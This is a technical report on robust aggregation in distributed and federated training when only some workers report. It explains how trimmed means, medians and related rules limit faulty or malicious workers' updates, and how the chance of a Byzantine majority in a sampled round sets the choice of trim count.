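# Robust aggregation in distributed training when only some workers report

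## How a training run combines updates when some workers do not report

Distributed training uses many machines at once to fit one machine-learning model. A central server holds the model's parameters, which are a long list of numbers, and *workers* compute how those numbers should change. The workers may be racks of chips in a data centre or people's phones. In federated learning, where workers are usually called "clients", the training data stay on each device and only the computed changes are sent to the server.

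When many machines train a model together, some will malfunction, and an attacker may control a few. Over the past decade, researchers have therefore proposed replacing plain averaging with *robust aggregators*, which combine the workers' contributions into a result that stays near the honest workers' average as long as few enough contributions are bad. The proofs for most of these aggregators assume that every worker reports every time. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026) point out in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* that real systems rarely meet this assumption.

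### One round

Training proceeds in *rounds*. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, set out a typical one:

1. The server picks some of the workers and sends them the current parameters $x_t$.
2. Each of these workers takes a few small steps on its own data. At every step it draws a training example, computes the gradient (the direction in which the model's error on that example rises fastest) and moves its copy of the parameters slightly the other way.
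3. The worker sends back its *update* $u_i$, the difference between the parameters it ended with and $x_t$.
4. The server combines the $m$ updates it receives with some rule $A$ and changes the model:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \gamma \, A(u_1, \dots, u_m),$$

where $\gamma$ is a step size. In other systems the worker sends the gradient itself, or a running average of its recent gradients (its momentum). The ordinary choice for $A$ is the mean.

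*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google trained a next-word predictor for its phone keyboard. The model had about 1.4 million parameters and needed 3,000 rounds of two to three minutes each, spread over five days. A few hundred phones typically take part in each round in that system.

### What one bad value does to a mean

Suppose five workers are training a model with a single parameter. Four honest workers send updates of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0, and the fifth sends −9. The mean of all five is −1.0, so the server takes a step of the correct size in the opposite direction.

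Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one worker with access to the other updates can force their mean to any value. The same is true of any other weighted sum in which every worker has nonzero weight. To turn the mean of $n$ values into a target $U$, the worker sends $nU$ minus the sum of the other values. In this example, the target is $-1$ and the other four values sum to $4$, so the worker sends $5 \times (-1) - 4 = -9$.

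The median of the same five numbers is 0.9. The *trimmed mean* drops the $k$ smallest and $k$ largest values and averages the rest. With $k = 1$, it discards −9 and 1.2 and returns 0.93. Neither result is quite 1.0, but the fifth worker now has very little influence. Whatever it sends, the trimmed mean stays between 0.93 and 1.07, and the median between 0.9 and 1.1.

For a model with many parameters the server does this separately for each one. If $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(m)}$ are the sorted values received for one parameter, then

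$$\mathrm{TM}_k = \frac{1}{m-2k} \sum_{i=k+1}^{m-k} x_{(i)}.$$

The *trim count* $k$ must be at least the number of bad values among the $m$, or an extreme one may remain in the average. It must also be less than $m/2$, or nothing is left to average. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines the rule by a fraction $\beta$ instead, so that $k = \beta m$. The two versions agree while $m$ is constant, but when the number of reports varies, a fixed $\beta$ changes the trim count in proportion to $m$.

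This report also refers to three other aggregators. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, scores each update by its summed squared distance to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, where $f$ is the assumed number of bad workers, and returns the update with the lowest score. Its proof requires $n > 2f + 2$. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) uses it because corrupted updates with less than half the total weight cannot move it arbitrarily far. Centered clipping, from *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020), starts at a reference point (by default the previous round's result), shortens each update's deviation from that point to at most a radius $\tau$, and adds the average of these deviations to the reference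 point. One bad update among $n$ therefore contributes at most $\tau/n$ to the shift in each pass.

These rules can give different results even when no worker is malicious. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit recogniser on data in which each digit was half as common as the one before. With Krum, the median and the geometric median, accuracy stalled at about 75% because these rules treated gradients from the rarer digits as outliers, and the model in effect learned only the two most common digits. Accuracy did not stall at that level with the trimmed mean or centered clipping.

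### Byzantine workers

In the literature, a *Byzantine* worker is one that may send anything, whether it is a phone with a failing memory chip or an attacker's machine. In the usual model, which both Yin and colleagues and Blanchard and colleagues use, Byzantine workers also know the algorithm and what the honest workers have computed, and they can collude.

Few real faults resemble a worst-case attack, but analyses assume one because nobody can list in advance how machines will misbehave. Yin and colleagues mention crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable channels alongside coordinated attacks. A bound that holds for every possible message covers all of these without a separate model of each, but it is pessimistic, and some work assumes less. Pillutla and colleagues distinguish several grades of corruption, from accidental faults through poisoned training data to arbitrary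 updates, and allow for every grade short of the full Byzantine case. Their method runs on top of an encryption protocol in which the devices carry out part of the aggregation, so even a corrupted device must follow those steps faithfully.

Even in the worst case, Blanchard and colleagues take the server to be reliable, and the Byzantine workers must number fewer than half of all workers. The Byzantine workers must also be the same ones throughout training. Karimireddy and colleagues show that if a different group could turn Byzantine in each round, no algorithm would be sure to converge to the optimum. They suggest that participants register beforehand, so that one attacker cannot pose as many workers. Registration is easier in a data centre than on phones, where Bonawitz and colleagues want people to take part anonymously and rely on a check that the device and the app are genuine.

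### Why workers go missing

Early theory rarely allowed for honest workers that do not report. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, reason that a machine must be Byzantine if the server receives nothing from it. Blanchard and colleagues have the server replace the missing message with a zero. Both conventions make sense if the network is synchronous and honest machines always answer. When the workers are phones, the zero rule does harm even without an attacker. If three of five honest workers are offline, for example, the server holds 0, 0, 0, 0.9 and 1.1, so the median is 0 and the model stops updating.

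*Partial participation*, in which only some workers report in a round, has several causes, and they differ in who decides which workers are missing.

The mildest reason for missing reports is random sampling by the server. Allouah and colleagues draw a fixed number of workers uniformly without replacement, while Otsuka and colleagues include each worker independently with some probability, so the number of reports varies. Servers sample to reduce communication, often with little loss. Bonawitz and colleagues saw diminishing returns beyond a few hundred phones per round. Random sampling is also the case best understood in theory, because the server, not the attacker, controls the selection.

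Devices may also be unavailable. The thesis *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) lists poor connections, low batteries and competing tasks as causes. Phones in Google's system join only while idle, charging and on an unmetered network, which mostly happens at night. Bonawitz and colleagues measured a fourfold swing in participation over 24 hours in a population centred on the United States. This kind of absence is also correlated with the data, because the phones available at a given hour tend to share a time zone.

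Some workers start a round but finish late. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz et al., 2019) describes the standard remedy. If a server needs $M$ reports and a fraction $d$ of devices is expected to fail, it starts with $M/(1-d)$ devices and may close the round as soon as $M$ have reported. In Google's system, between 6% and 10% of devices dropped out, and the server typically selected 130% of its target. If it stopped exactly at the target, then for every 100 reports it used, it would reject roughly 17 to 22 phones only because they were slow. Closing the round early also favours a worker that skips the computation and sends a made-up value.

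Language model training also uses this practice. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) split a training cluster at Google into semi-independent groups of chips called learners, so that one hardware failure does not stall the rest. By default, the server needs only one learner to report before it updates the model, but it waits a short grace period for more. In a test with eight learners of unequal speed, removing the grace period meant the server usually received one report at a time, and the average score on image tasks fell from 37.0 to 25.7. The design addresses hardware failures, not hostile learners. If the only learner to report in a round were hostile, no aggregator could protect the model, because there would be no other report to compare with.

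The hardest case is the one where workers choose when to appear. Google's phones, in the words of Bonawitz and colleagues, "attend and leave computation rounds at will", and an attacker can use that freedom. If $f$ of $N$ workers are Byzantine and show up with probability $p_B$, while honest ones show up with probability $p_H$, their share among those present is about

$$\frac{f p_B}{f p_B + (N-f)\,p_H},$$

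a formula that Maric and Abbas (2026) give in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*. Let 10% of workers be Byzantine and always present, and let honest workers be present a tenth of the time. The Byzantine share of those present is then about 53%. Uniform sampling by the server does not help here, because the server can only sample from whoever turned up. Malinovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, left non-uniform sampling and arbitrary participation to future work.

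### The guarantee and the promise

An aggregator combines only the updates that arrive, and the workers who sent them form the *reporting set*. Every guarantee for the trimmed mean or its relatives assumes a limit on how many of these updates are Byzantine. Designers usually promise that fewer than half of all workers are Byzantine. The reporting set includes all workers when everyone reports, but under partial participation it can contain too many Byzantine workers for the guarantee to apply, even if they make up fewer than half of all workers.

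Take ten workers, three of them Byzantine and always sending −9, with five reporting per round. The promise holds comfortably at 30%. The outcome depends on which five report:

| Updates received | Mean | Trimmed mean, k = 1 | Trimmed mean, k = 2 (the median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −9, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 | −1.0 | 0.93 | 0.9 |
| −9, −9, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 | −3.04 | −2.43 | 0.8 |
| −9, −9, −9, 0.9, 1.1 | −5.0 | −5.7 | −9 |

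With two Byzantine reports, honest workers are still the majority, but a server that had fixed $k = 1$ already updates the model in the wrong direction. The trimmed mean can therefore fail well before attackers send half of the reports, if the server has set the trim count too low for that round. With three Byzantine reports, no trim count helps, and both robust rules do worse than the plain mean because they discard honest values as outliers.

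A round in which at least half of the reporting set is Byzantine is a *corrupt-majority round*. Suppose three attackers send values near −9 and two honest workers send values near 1. A better formula applied to these five numbers would not help, because the server would receive the same list if the three were honest and the two were attackers. To distinguish the two cases, the server needs information from outside the round, such as what the same workers sent earlier.

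Some analyses assume that Byzantine workers are a minority of those sampled in every round. Data and Diggavi, for example, assume that they are fewer than a third. Allouah and colleagues object that this need not hold, and that with small samples, a long run will very probably include a round with a Byzantine majority. Maric and Abbas rightly note that such a round can break the guarantee without ruining the model, since the harm depends on what the attackers send and on the state of the model.

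### A good model and a faithful run

Partial participation raises two easily confused questions: whether training still reaches a good model, and whether anyone can show that the training ran as declared. The second question concerns the *integrity* of a run, which means that the final model results from the declared procedure, within numerical tolerance.

With a robust aggregator, a training run may produce an accurate model even if a fifth of the workers invented their updates instead of following the declared procedure. A team can also follow that procedure exactly on bad data and get a bad model. Robust aggregation mostly helps with accuracy. It limits how far an update can pull the result, but it accepts an invented update that is close to the honest ones. Blanchard and colleagues noticed this gap in 2017 when they considered having the machines agree on each update, because the machines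 could not check that anyone had computed it correctly from real data.

Whether an outsider could check a training run depends on what records the operator keeps. Google's system for training on phones holds individual updates only in memory and writes nothing to storage until it has combined them. Bonawitz and colleagues say this protects users because an intruder would find no logs to steal. An optional encryption layer reveals only sums of updates to the server. Douillard and colleagues, who run their own hardware, log enough about the order of events to replay a run deterministically. An *audit* recomputes a randomly chosen part of the training and compares the result with what a worker reported. It needs the starting parameters, the data and the individual update for that part, but Google's system discards individual updates by design.

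## What the trimmed mean guarantees when every worker reports

Full participation is the easiest case to analyse, because the same workers report in every round and the Byzantine share never changes. Researchers have proved two kinds of guarantee for it. Statistical guarantees bound the distance between the trained model and the best one, assuming the training data are random draws. Worst-case guarantees allow the updates to be arbitrary vectors and bound the distance between the aggregate and the honest average. Both bounds depend on the number of reports, so they show how much the guarantees weaken when fewer workers report.

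Here, $m$ workers report and $f$ of them are Byzantine, so the Byzantine fraction is $\alpha = f/m$. Each worker holds $s$ training examples, and the model has $d$ parameters.

### Error rates for random data

Yin and colleagues study a setting where every worker draws its $s$ examples independently from the same distribution and keeps them for the whole run. In each round, the honest workers send the gradient averaged over all their examples, and the server takes the trimmed mean. The target is $w^*$, the parameters with the lowest expected loss on new examples.

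Their main result concerns strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere at a rate of at least $\lambda$, like a bowl. With high probability, the parameters after $T$ rounds satisfy

$$\|w_T - w^*\| \le \left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{L+\lambda}\right)^{T} \|w_0 - w^*\| + \frac{2}{\lambda}\Delta,$$

where $L$ is the largest curvature and, up to constants and a logarithmic factor,

$$\Delta \approx \frac{v\,d}{\epsilon}\left(\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{sm}}\right).$$

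As before, $\beta = k/m$ is the share trimmed at each end, and it must lie between $\alpha$ and $\tfrac12 - \epsilon$. The constant $v$ measures how often extreme gradients occur. The first term of the bound shrinks with every round, but $\Delta$ stays constant. For convex losses without the bowl shape, a multiple of $\Delta$ bounds the excess loss. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, the theorem guarantees only that the gradient's length is at most $\sqrt2\,\Delta$ in some round.

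If the server trims a constant multiple of the true Byzantine share, the rate is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{sm}}.$$

A single worker's gradient has a sampling error of about $1/\sqrt{s}$, and averaging over $m$ workers reduces this to $1/\sqrt{sm}$. The Byzantine workers can add a bias of about $\alpha$ times one worker's sampling error.

No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Yin and colleagues show this for estimating the mean of a Gaussian when each worker is Byzantine with probability $\alpha$. If the true mean moved by $\alpha/\sqrt{s}$, only about a fraction $\alpha$ of the honest reports would look different, and the Byzantine workers can send reports that hide the change.

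The coordinate-wise median has the same rate plus a term of $1/s$, because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. This extra term is no larger than the averaging term when each worker holds at least as many examples as there are workers. With 1,000 phones and 10 examples on each, however, the extra term is 0.1, ten times the averaging term of 0.01.

Now take 1,000 examples per worker and 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine. Without constants, the rate for the trimmed mean is

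$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{1000}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{100{,}000}} \approx 0.0032 + 0.0032 = 0.0063.$$

With 10 workers reporting, 3 of them Byzantine, it is

$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{1000}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0095 + 0.0100 = 0.0195,$$

about three times as much. Roughly half of the increase would occur even if only one of the ten were Byzantine, simply because the server averages over fewer workers. The comparison fits a single round better than a whole run. If a different ten workers reported each time, the run would draw on more data than ten fixed workers hold, and the theorem does not cover that case.

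### What the rates assume

The reason for the tail condition is easiest to see with a single parameter. Suppose that the honest workers' average lies within $a$ of the true gradient and that every honest worker's value lies within $h$ of it. Yin and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean is then off by at most

$$\frac{a + 3\beta h}{1 - 2\beta}.$$

This follows from writing the sum of the kept values as the sum of the honest values, minus the honest values that the server trims, plus the Byzantine values that it keeps. The server trims at most $2k$ honest values, each off by at most $h$, and keeps at most $f \le k$ Byzantine ones. If the server keeps a Byzantine value, the other $f-1$ are too few to fill the $k$ trimmed places at either end, so an honest value lies beyond it on each side and it is also off by at most $h$.

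The guarantee now depends on $h$, the largest deviation among the honest workers. Yin and colleagues assume that gradients are *sub-exponential*, meaning that the probability of a large deviation falls at least exponentially with its size. Under this assumption, $h$ is only slightly larger than a typical deviation. If gradients occasionally take huge values, an attacker can send more extreme values without having them trimmed. The median's guarantee requires only a bound on skewness.

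The denominator also matters. With $a = 1/\sqrt{sm}$ and $h = 1/\sqrt{s}$, the formula gives 0.016 with 100 reports and 0.096 with 10, if the server trims exactly the Byzantine share. The proven bound therefore grows about sixfold, compared with threefold for the simplified rate.

The server must also know an upper bound on the Byzantine share. A loose bound reduces accuracy, because the rate grows with the share trimmed, even when no attackers are present. With 100 workers of whom 10 are Byzantine, trimming 30% at each end instead of 10% doubles the simplified rate. The median does not require such a bound.

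The independence assumption allows workers to reuse the same examples in every round, even though the current parameters then depend on the data that will produce the next gradient. Yin and colleagues handle this dependence by proving their bound for all possible parameters at once, using a fine grid over the parameter space. But the assumption also requires every honest worker to draw from the same distribution, which is rarely true of people's phones.

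The grid is also one reason why the guarantee weakens as models grow. The bound for the trimmed mean is proportional to $d$, whereas the lower bound contains only $\sqrt{d/(sm)}$ and $\alpha/\sqrt{s}$, so the rate is optimal in $\alpha$, $s$ and $m$ but may not be in $d$. The theorem for the median requires $\sqrt{d \log(\cdot)/(m(1-\alpha))}$ to be below one half. This takes more than four times as many workers as parameters, a condition that practically no neural network meets. These results describe how errors scale, but they do not guarantee a specific error for a real model with a million parameters.

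### A guarantee for any set of updates

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, separate the aggregator from the data. An aggregator $A$ is $(m, f, \kappa)$-*robust* if, for any vectors $u_1, \dots, u_m$ and every subset $S$ of $m - f$ of them,

$$\|A(u_1,\dots,u_m) - \bar u_S\|^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|u_i - \bar u_S\|^2,$$

where $\bar u_S$ is the average over $S$. Other papers write the same property as $(n, b, \kappa)$-robustness.

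The server does not know which updates are honest, so the definition covers every subset that could be the honest one. If $f$ workers are Byzantine, the honest updates are one of these subsets, and the inequality holds for them whatever the attackers know or send. The inequality contains no probabilities. The data distribution and the dependence between rounds affect only its right-hand side, which is the spread of the honest updates. If all honest workers send the same vector, the spread is zero and the aggregator must return that vector exactly.

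No aggregator can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(m-2f)$. Suppose ten workers report, at most three are Byzantine, and the server receives seven zeros and three ones. The seven zeros could be the honest updates, and they have no spread, so the aggregator must return 0. But the honest updates could also be the three ones and four of the zeros. Their average is 3/7 and their variance is 12/49, so returning 0 gives a squared error of 9/49, which is 0.75 times the variance. If half or more of the updates could be Byzantine, the same argument leads to a contradiction, so no finite $\kappa$ exists.

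For the trimmed mean with $k = f$, Allouah and colleagues prove

$$\kappa = \frac{6f}{m-2f}\left(1 + \frac{f}{m-2f}\right).$$

Proving this for one parameter is enough, because squared distances add up across parameters. The server keeps up to $f$ Byzantine values and discards up to $2f$ honest ones, so the values it keeps differ from the honest values in at most $3f$ places. Each Byzantine value it keeps lies between two discarded honest values, at least one of which is at least as far from the honest average. The discarded honest values therefore account for at least half of the total squared deviation, which gives the factor $2 \times 3f$.

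The factor of 6 comes from this method of proof, and a more direct argument removes it. Sort the honest values as $h_1 \le \dots \le h_{m-f}$ and the received values as $x_1 \le \dots \le x_m$. Adding $f$ values to the honest ones moves each honest value up by at most $f$ places, so $h_{i-f} \le x_i \le h_i$ for every $x_i$ the server keeps. The trimmed mean therefore lies between the average of the $m-2f$ smallest honest values and the average of the $m-2f$ largest. (In the five-worker example earlier, these averages are 0.93 and 1.07.) By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of any $m-2f$ of $m-f$ numbers is within $\sqrt{f/(m-2f)}$ standard deviations of the average of all $m-f$. So the trimmed mean's $\kappa$ is exactly $f/(m-2f)$, the lowest possible.

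| Values of κ | 100 reports, 10 Byzantine | 10 reports, 3 Byzantine |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any aggregator | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| Trimmed mean, direct argument | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| Trimmed mean, published bound | 0.84 | 7.9 |
| Median and geometric median, published bound | 5.1 | 12.3 |
| Krum (a slight variant), published bound | 6.8 | 10.5 |

This also yields a finite-sample bound with explicit constants. Let $V^2$ be the variance of the gradient on a single example, summed over all parameters. If the honest workers draw their data independently from one distribution, then for parameters chosen independently of the data, the root-mean-square error of the trimmed mean is at most

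$$\frac{V}{\sqrt{s}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{f}{m-2f}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{m-f}}\right).$$

The first term is the distance from the honest average, and the second is the honest average's sampling error. The bracket equals 0.46 for 100 reports with 10 Byzantine and 1.24 for 10 reports with 3 Byzantine, which is 2.7 times as large. The bound requires only a finite variance, and it depends on the dimension only through $V$. Its drawback is that the Byzantine term scales with $\sqrt{\alpha}$ when $\alpha$ is small, whereas Yin and colleagues assume light tails and get a term that scales with $\alpha$. With 1% of workers Byzantine, these factors are about 0.1 and 0.01.

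### Why the median and Krum need an averaging step

The table shows a large gap between the trimmed mean and the other aggregators when few workers are Byzantine, and better proofs cannot close it. Suppose half of the honest workers send −1 and the other half send +1, so their average is 0. A single Byzantine worker sending +1 creates a majority, so the median, the geometric median and Krum all return +1. *Fixing by Mixing* uses this example to prove that $\kappa$ is at least 1/3 for these three rules, however small the Byzantine share.

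They therefore fail a related definition in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020). Let $\delta$ be the Byzantine share and let $\rho^2$ bound the expected squared distance between any two honest updates. An aggregator meets the $(\delta, c)$ definition if its expected squared distance from the honest average is at most $c\,\delta\rho^2$, so the error must vanish as the Byzantine share goes to zero. The trimmed mean meets this definition on its own, since any aggregator with robustness constant $\kappa$ satisfies it with $c = \kappa m/(2f)$.

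The failure also appears without an attacker, as in the digit experiment described earlier. When Karimireddy and colleagues split an imbalanced set of digits among 20 honest workers, giving each different data, plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the median 80.4%. Larger batches solve the problem when workers draw from the same distribution, because they make the gradients more alike, but they did not solve it here because the workers' data differed.

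Karimireddy and colleagues address this with *bucketing*. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of $r$, averages each group and passes the averages to a median or Krum. Averaging reduces the variance by a factor of $r$, but one Byzantine update contaminates its whole group's average, so the Byzantine share can grow by the same factor. They choose the largest $r$ that keeps the contaminated share below one half for the medians and below one quarter for Krum.

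Bucketing works only if fewer than half of the group averages can be contaminated. With 100 reports, 10 of them Byzantine, groups of four produce 25 averages, of which at most 10 are contaminated, so the median is still robust. With 10 reports, 3 of them Byzantine, even groups of two produce five averages, of which three may be contaminated, so the server can't use bucketing.

Allouah and colleagues object that shuffling reduces the variance only on average, so an unlucky shuffle may leave it unchanged, and attackers can exploit such rounds. *Fixing by Mixing* proposes to replace each update by the average of its $m-f$ nearest neighbours, including itself. If an aggregator has constant $\kappa$, adding this step gives it a constant of at most

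$$\kappa' = \frac{8f}{m-f}(\kappa + 1).$$

When one of 100 workers is Byzantine, mixing lowers the proven constant for the median from 4.1 to 0.41. When 10 are Byzantine, the constant rises from 5.1 to 5.4, so the theorem shows no gain, although mixing may still help in practice.

### The error that more rounds cannot remove

A bounded $\kappa$ keeps each aggregate close to the honest average, relative to the honest spread. If honest workers hold different data, that spread does not disappear as training proceeds. Let the heterogeneity $\zeta^2$ bound the average squared distance between the honest workers' true gradients and their mean. For gradient descent with a $\kappa$-robust aggregator, Allouah and colleagues prove that the gradient at the model they select satisfies

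$$\|\nabla F(\hat w)\|^2 \le 4\kappa\zeta^2 + \frac{4L\,(F(w_0) - F^*)}{T},$$

where $F$ is the average loss of the honest workers and $F^*$ its lowest value. The second term vanishes as $T$ grows, but the first does not depend on $T$. Some floor of this kind is unavoidable: for every algorithm there are cases in which it is at least of order $(f/m)\,\zeta^2$. A server cannot tell a Byzantine worker from an honest one with unusual data, and whichever way it treats the unusual update, it will sometimes be wrong.

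Gradient noise can add to the floor. When workers compute gradients on randomly chosen examples, honest updates differ even if the workers' data are alike. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Allouah and colleagues find a floor of order

$$\frac{f}{m}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \zeta^2\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the gradient noise and $K$ the number of local steps before each report. More local steps average out the noise but leave the heterogeneity untouched. Momentum can do better. If every honest worker sends a running average of its gradients, the noise term in *Fixing by Mixing* falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$ and only the heterogeneity remains. But in that analysis, every honest worker refreshes its momentum in every round. If workers instead send only freshly sampled gradients, with nothing carried over from earlier rounds, a server that does not track who sent what cannot remove the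 noise floor.

Even a constant $\zeta^2$ is often too optimistic. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give a regression example with one parameter $\theta$ and two honest workers. One worker's gradient is $\theta$ and the other's is always 0, so the spread is $\theta^2/4$, which has no upper limit. They therefore let the spread grow with the overall gradient:

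$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\|\nabla F_i(w) - \nabla F(w)\|^2 \le \zeta^2 + B^2\|\nabla F(w)\|^2,$$

where $S$ is now the set of honest workers. In the regression example, $B = 1$ and $\zeta = 0$.

Under this condition, the *breakdown point*, the Byzantine share at which no algorithm can guarantee anything, drops from 1/2 to $1/(2+B^2)$. Below it, the loss in the worst case exceeds its minimum by at least

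$$\frac{\zeta^2}{8\lambda}\cdot\frac{f}{m-(2+B^2)f}.$$

The proof constructs two scenarios with different sets of honest workers but identical messages, so the server must return the same model in both. The workers that are honest in both scenarios have nearly flat losses and contribute little information. The rest have steep losses with minima far apart, so any model is bad in at least one scenario. A larger $B$ allows the first group's losses to be flatter and the other workers' minima to be farther apart.

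With $B = 1$, the breakdown point is one third. Three Byzantine workers among ten are below it, but the last fraction in the bound is 3, compared with 0.14 for ten among a hundred, so the unavoidable error is 21 times as large. The guarantee no longer holds with four Byzantine workers among ten, or with three if $B^2 = 2$.

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, simplify the theory by treating the whole system as ordinary gradient descent with an inaccurate gradient. A $\kappa$-robust aggregator returns a gradient whose squared error is at most $\kappa\zeta^2 + \kappa B^2\|\nabla F\|^2$. For strongly convex losses, existing results on inexact gradients then guarantee convergence whenever $\kappa B^2 < 1$, with a remaining excess loss of at most

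$$\frac{\kappa\zeta^2}{\lambda(1-\kappa B^2)}.$$

With $\kappa = f/(m-2f)$, the condition $\kappa B^2 < 1$ becomes $f/m < 1/(2+B^2)$, whose right-hand side is exactly the breakdown point, and the remaining error becomes eight times the lower bound. With full gradients, the trimmed mean therefore tolerates as many Byzantine workers as any method can. With the published $\kappa$ of 7.9 for three Byzantine workers among ten, the condition would fail at $B = 1$, and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

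The result also shows that a high Byzantine share slows training. For a given step size, progress per round is proportional to $1 - \kappa B^2$, which at $B = 1$ is 0.875 for ten Byzantine workers among a hundred and 0.25 for three among ten. Gaucher and colleagues analyse an accelerated method that needs fewer rounds but requires $\kappa B^2$ below about $\sqrt{\lambda/L}$. With $L/\lambda = 25$, this limit is about 0.2, so the condition holds for ten among a hundred but not for three among ten.

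These floors concern the loss on the workers' own data. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, study performance on new data through *stability*, the effect that replacing one training example has on the final model. With plain averaging and no Byzantine workers, this effect shrinks in proportion to the total number of examples. Robust aggregation adds to the bound on this effect a term proportional to $\sqrt\kappa$ that more data do not reduce. This term accumulates over the rounds for convex losses but not for strongly convex ones.

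Boudou and colleagues also use a stricter definition of robustness, which replaces the total spread of the honest updates with their spread in the single direction where they vary most. This helps in high dimension, where small noise in each of a million parameters adds up to a large total. However, the $m-f$ honest updates vary in at most $m-f-1$ directions, so for the same $\kappa$ the stricter bound can be smaller by a factor of at most $m-f-1$. This factor is 89 for ten Byzantine workers among a hundred and 6 for three among ten.

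### Which assumptions depend on the number of reports

When some workers do not report, $m$ and $f$ refer to the reporting set and can change in every round.

| Assumption | Where it matters | Does it depend on who reports? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half of the received updates are Byzantine | Every guarantee | Yes |
| The Byzantine share is below $1/(2+B^2)$ | Heterogeneous data | Yes |
| The trim count is at least the number of Byzantine updates received | Trimmed mean | Yes, so a count that is safe in one round may be too low in the next |
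| Enough honest workers report to average out sampling error | Statistical rates | Yes |
| There are more than four times as many workers as parameters | Statistical rate of the median | Yes |
| Groups can be averaged without too many being contaminated | Bucketing | Yes |
| Every honest worker refreshes its momentum in each round | Removal of the noise floor | Yes |
| The honest workers who report represent all honest workers | The honest average as a target | Yes, if absence is related to the data |
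| All honest workers draw from one distribution | Statistical rates | No |
| Extreme gradients are rare | Statistical rate of the trimmed mean | No |
| The loss is smooth and, for the strongest results, strongly convex | Convergence | No |

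## How likely the reporting workers are to break the guarantee

Suppose $b$ of the $N$ workers are Byzantine, and in a given round $m$ workers report, $f$ of them Byzantine. If the server trims $k$ values at each end, the trimmed mean's guarantee covers that round only if $f \le k$. A server that picks workers at random cannot control $f$, but it can calculate the probability that $f$ exceeds $k$.

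### The odds for a random sample

If the server draws $m$ workers uniformly without replacement, all $\binom{N}{m}$ possible reporting sets are equally likely. A set with exactly $i$ Byzantine workers combines $i$ of the $b$ Byzantine workers with $m-i$ of the $N-b$ honest ones. The chance that a round exceeds the trim count is therefore

$$\Pr[f > k] = \sum_{i=k+1}^{\min(b,m)} \frac{\binom{b}{i}\binom{N-b}{m-i}}{\binom{N}{m}},$$

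which is the upper tail of the hypergeometric distribution.

Take 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine, and let the server sample 10 per round. The average sample contains two Byzantine workers.

| Trim count k | Chance that a round has more than k Byzantine reports | κ in the other rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 0.125 |
| 2 | 32% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 2 |

A trim count of 2, the average number of Byzantine workers among those reporting, fails in almost a third of rounds. The highest possible count is 4, since trimming five values at each end would leave nothing to average, and it still fails in the 2.5% of rounds with five or more Byzantine workers. If the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one such round passes one half after 27 rounds and reaches 92% after 100. The chance of avoiding such rounds shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, which is more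 exact than Otsuka and colleagues' statement that the chance of having at least one grows exponentially.

*Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* warns that Byzantine workers who form a majority can ruin the whole training run in one communication round.

Larger samples reduce the risk quickly. If the server samples 20 of the same 100 workers, at least half of the sample is Byzantine in 0.065% of rounds. With a sample of 30, this falls to 0.0004%. The total number of workers matters much less. If 20% of workers are Byzantine, at least half of a 10-worker sample is Byzantine in 2.5% of rounds when there are 100 workers and in 3.3% when there are a million.

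Adding a single worker to the sample can increase the risk. The chance that at least half of the sample is Byzantine is 1.5% for nine workers, 2.5% for ten and 0.75% for eleven. Five Byzantine workers make up at least half of a sample of nine or ten, and the sample of ten is more likely to include five because it has one more worker. The risk falls at eleven because six workers must then be Byzantine.

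### Choosing the trim count

The table applies when exactly ten workers report. If the server instead includes each of the 100 workers independently with probability 0.1, the number of reports varies around ten, and a trim count fixed in advance no longer works. A server that trims four values at each end has none left when eight or fewer workers report, which happens in 32% of rounds.

Trimming a fixed fraction avoids this problem but can remove too few values when few workers report. A server that trims 20% at each end removes the right number when all 100 workers report. With ten reports it trims two at each end, which is too few in 32% of rounds. With four reports, 20% rounds down to zero, so the server takes a plain mean, even though at least one of the four is Byzantine with probability 60%. A small sample needs a larger trimmed fraction because its Byzantine share varies more. Maric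 and Abbas therefore recommend recomputing the trim count every round from the number of reports, with a wider margin when few arrive.

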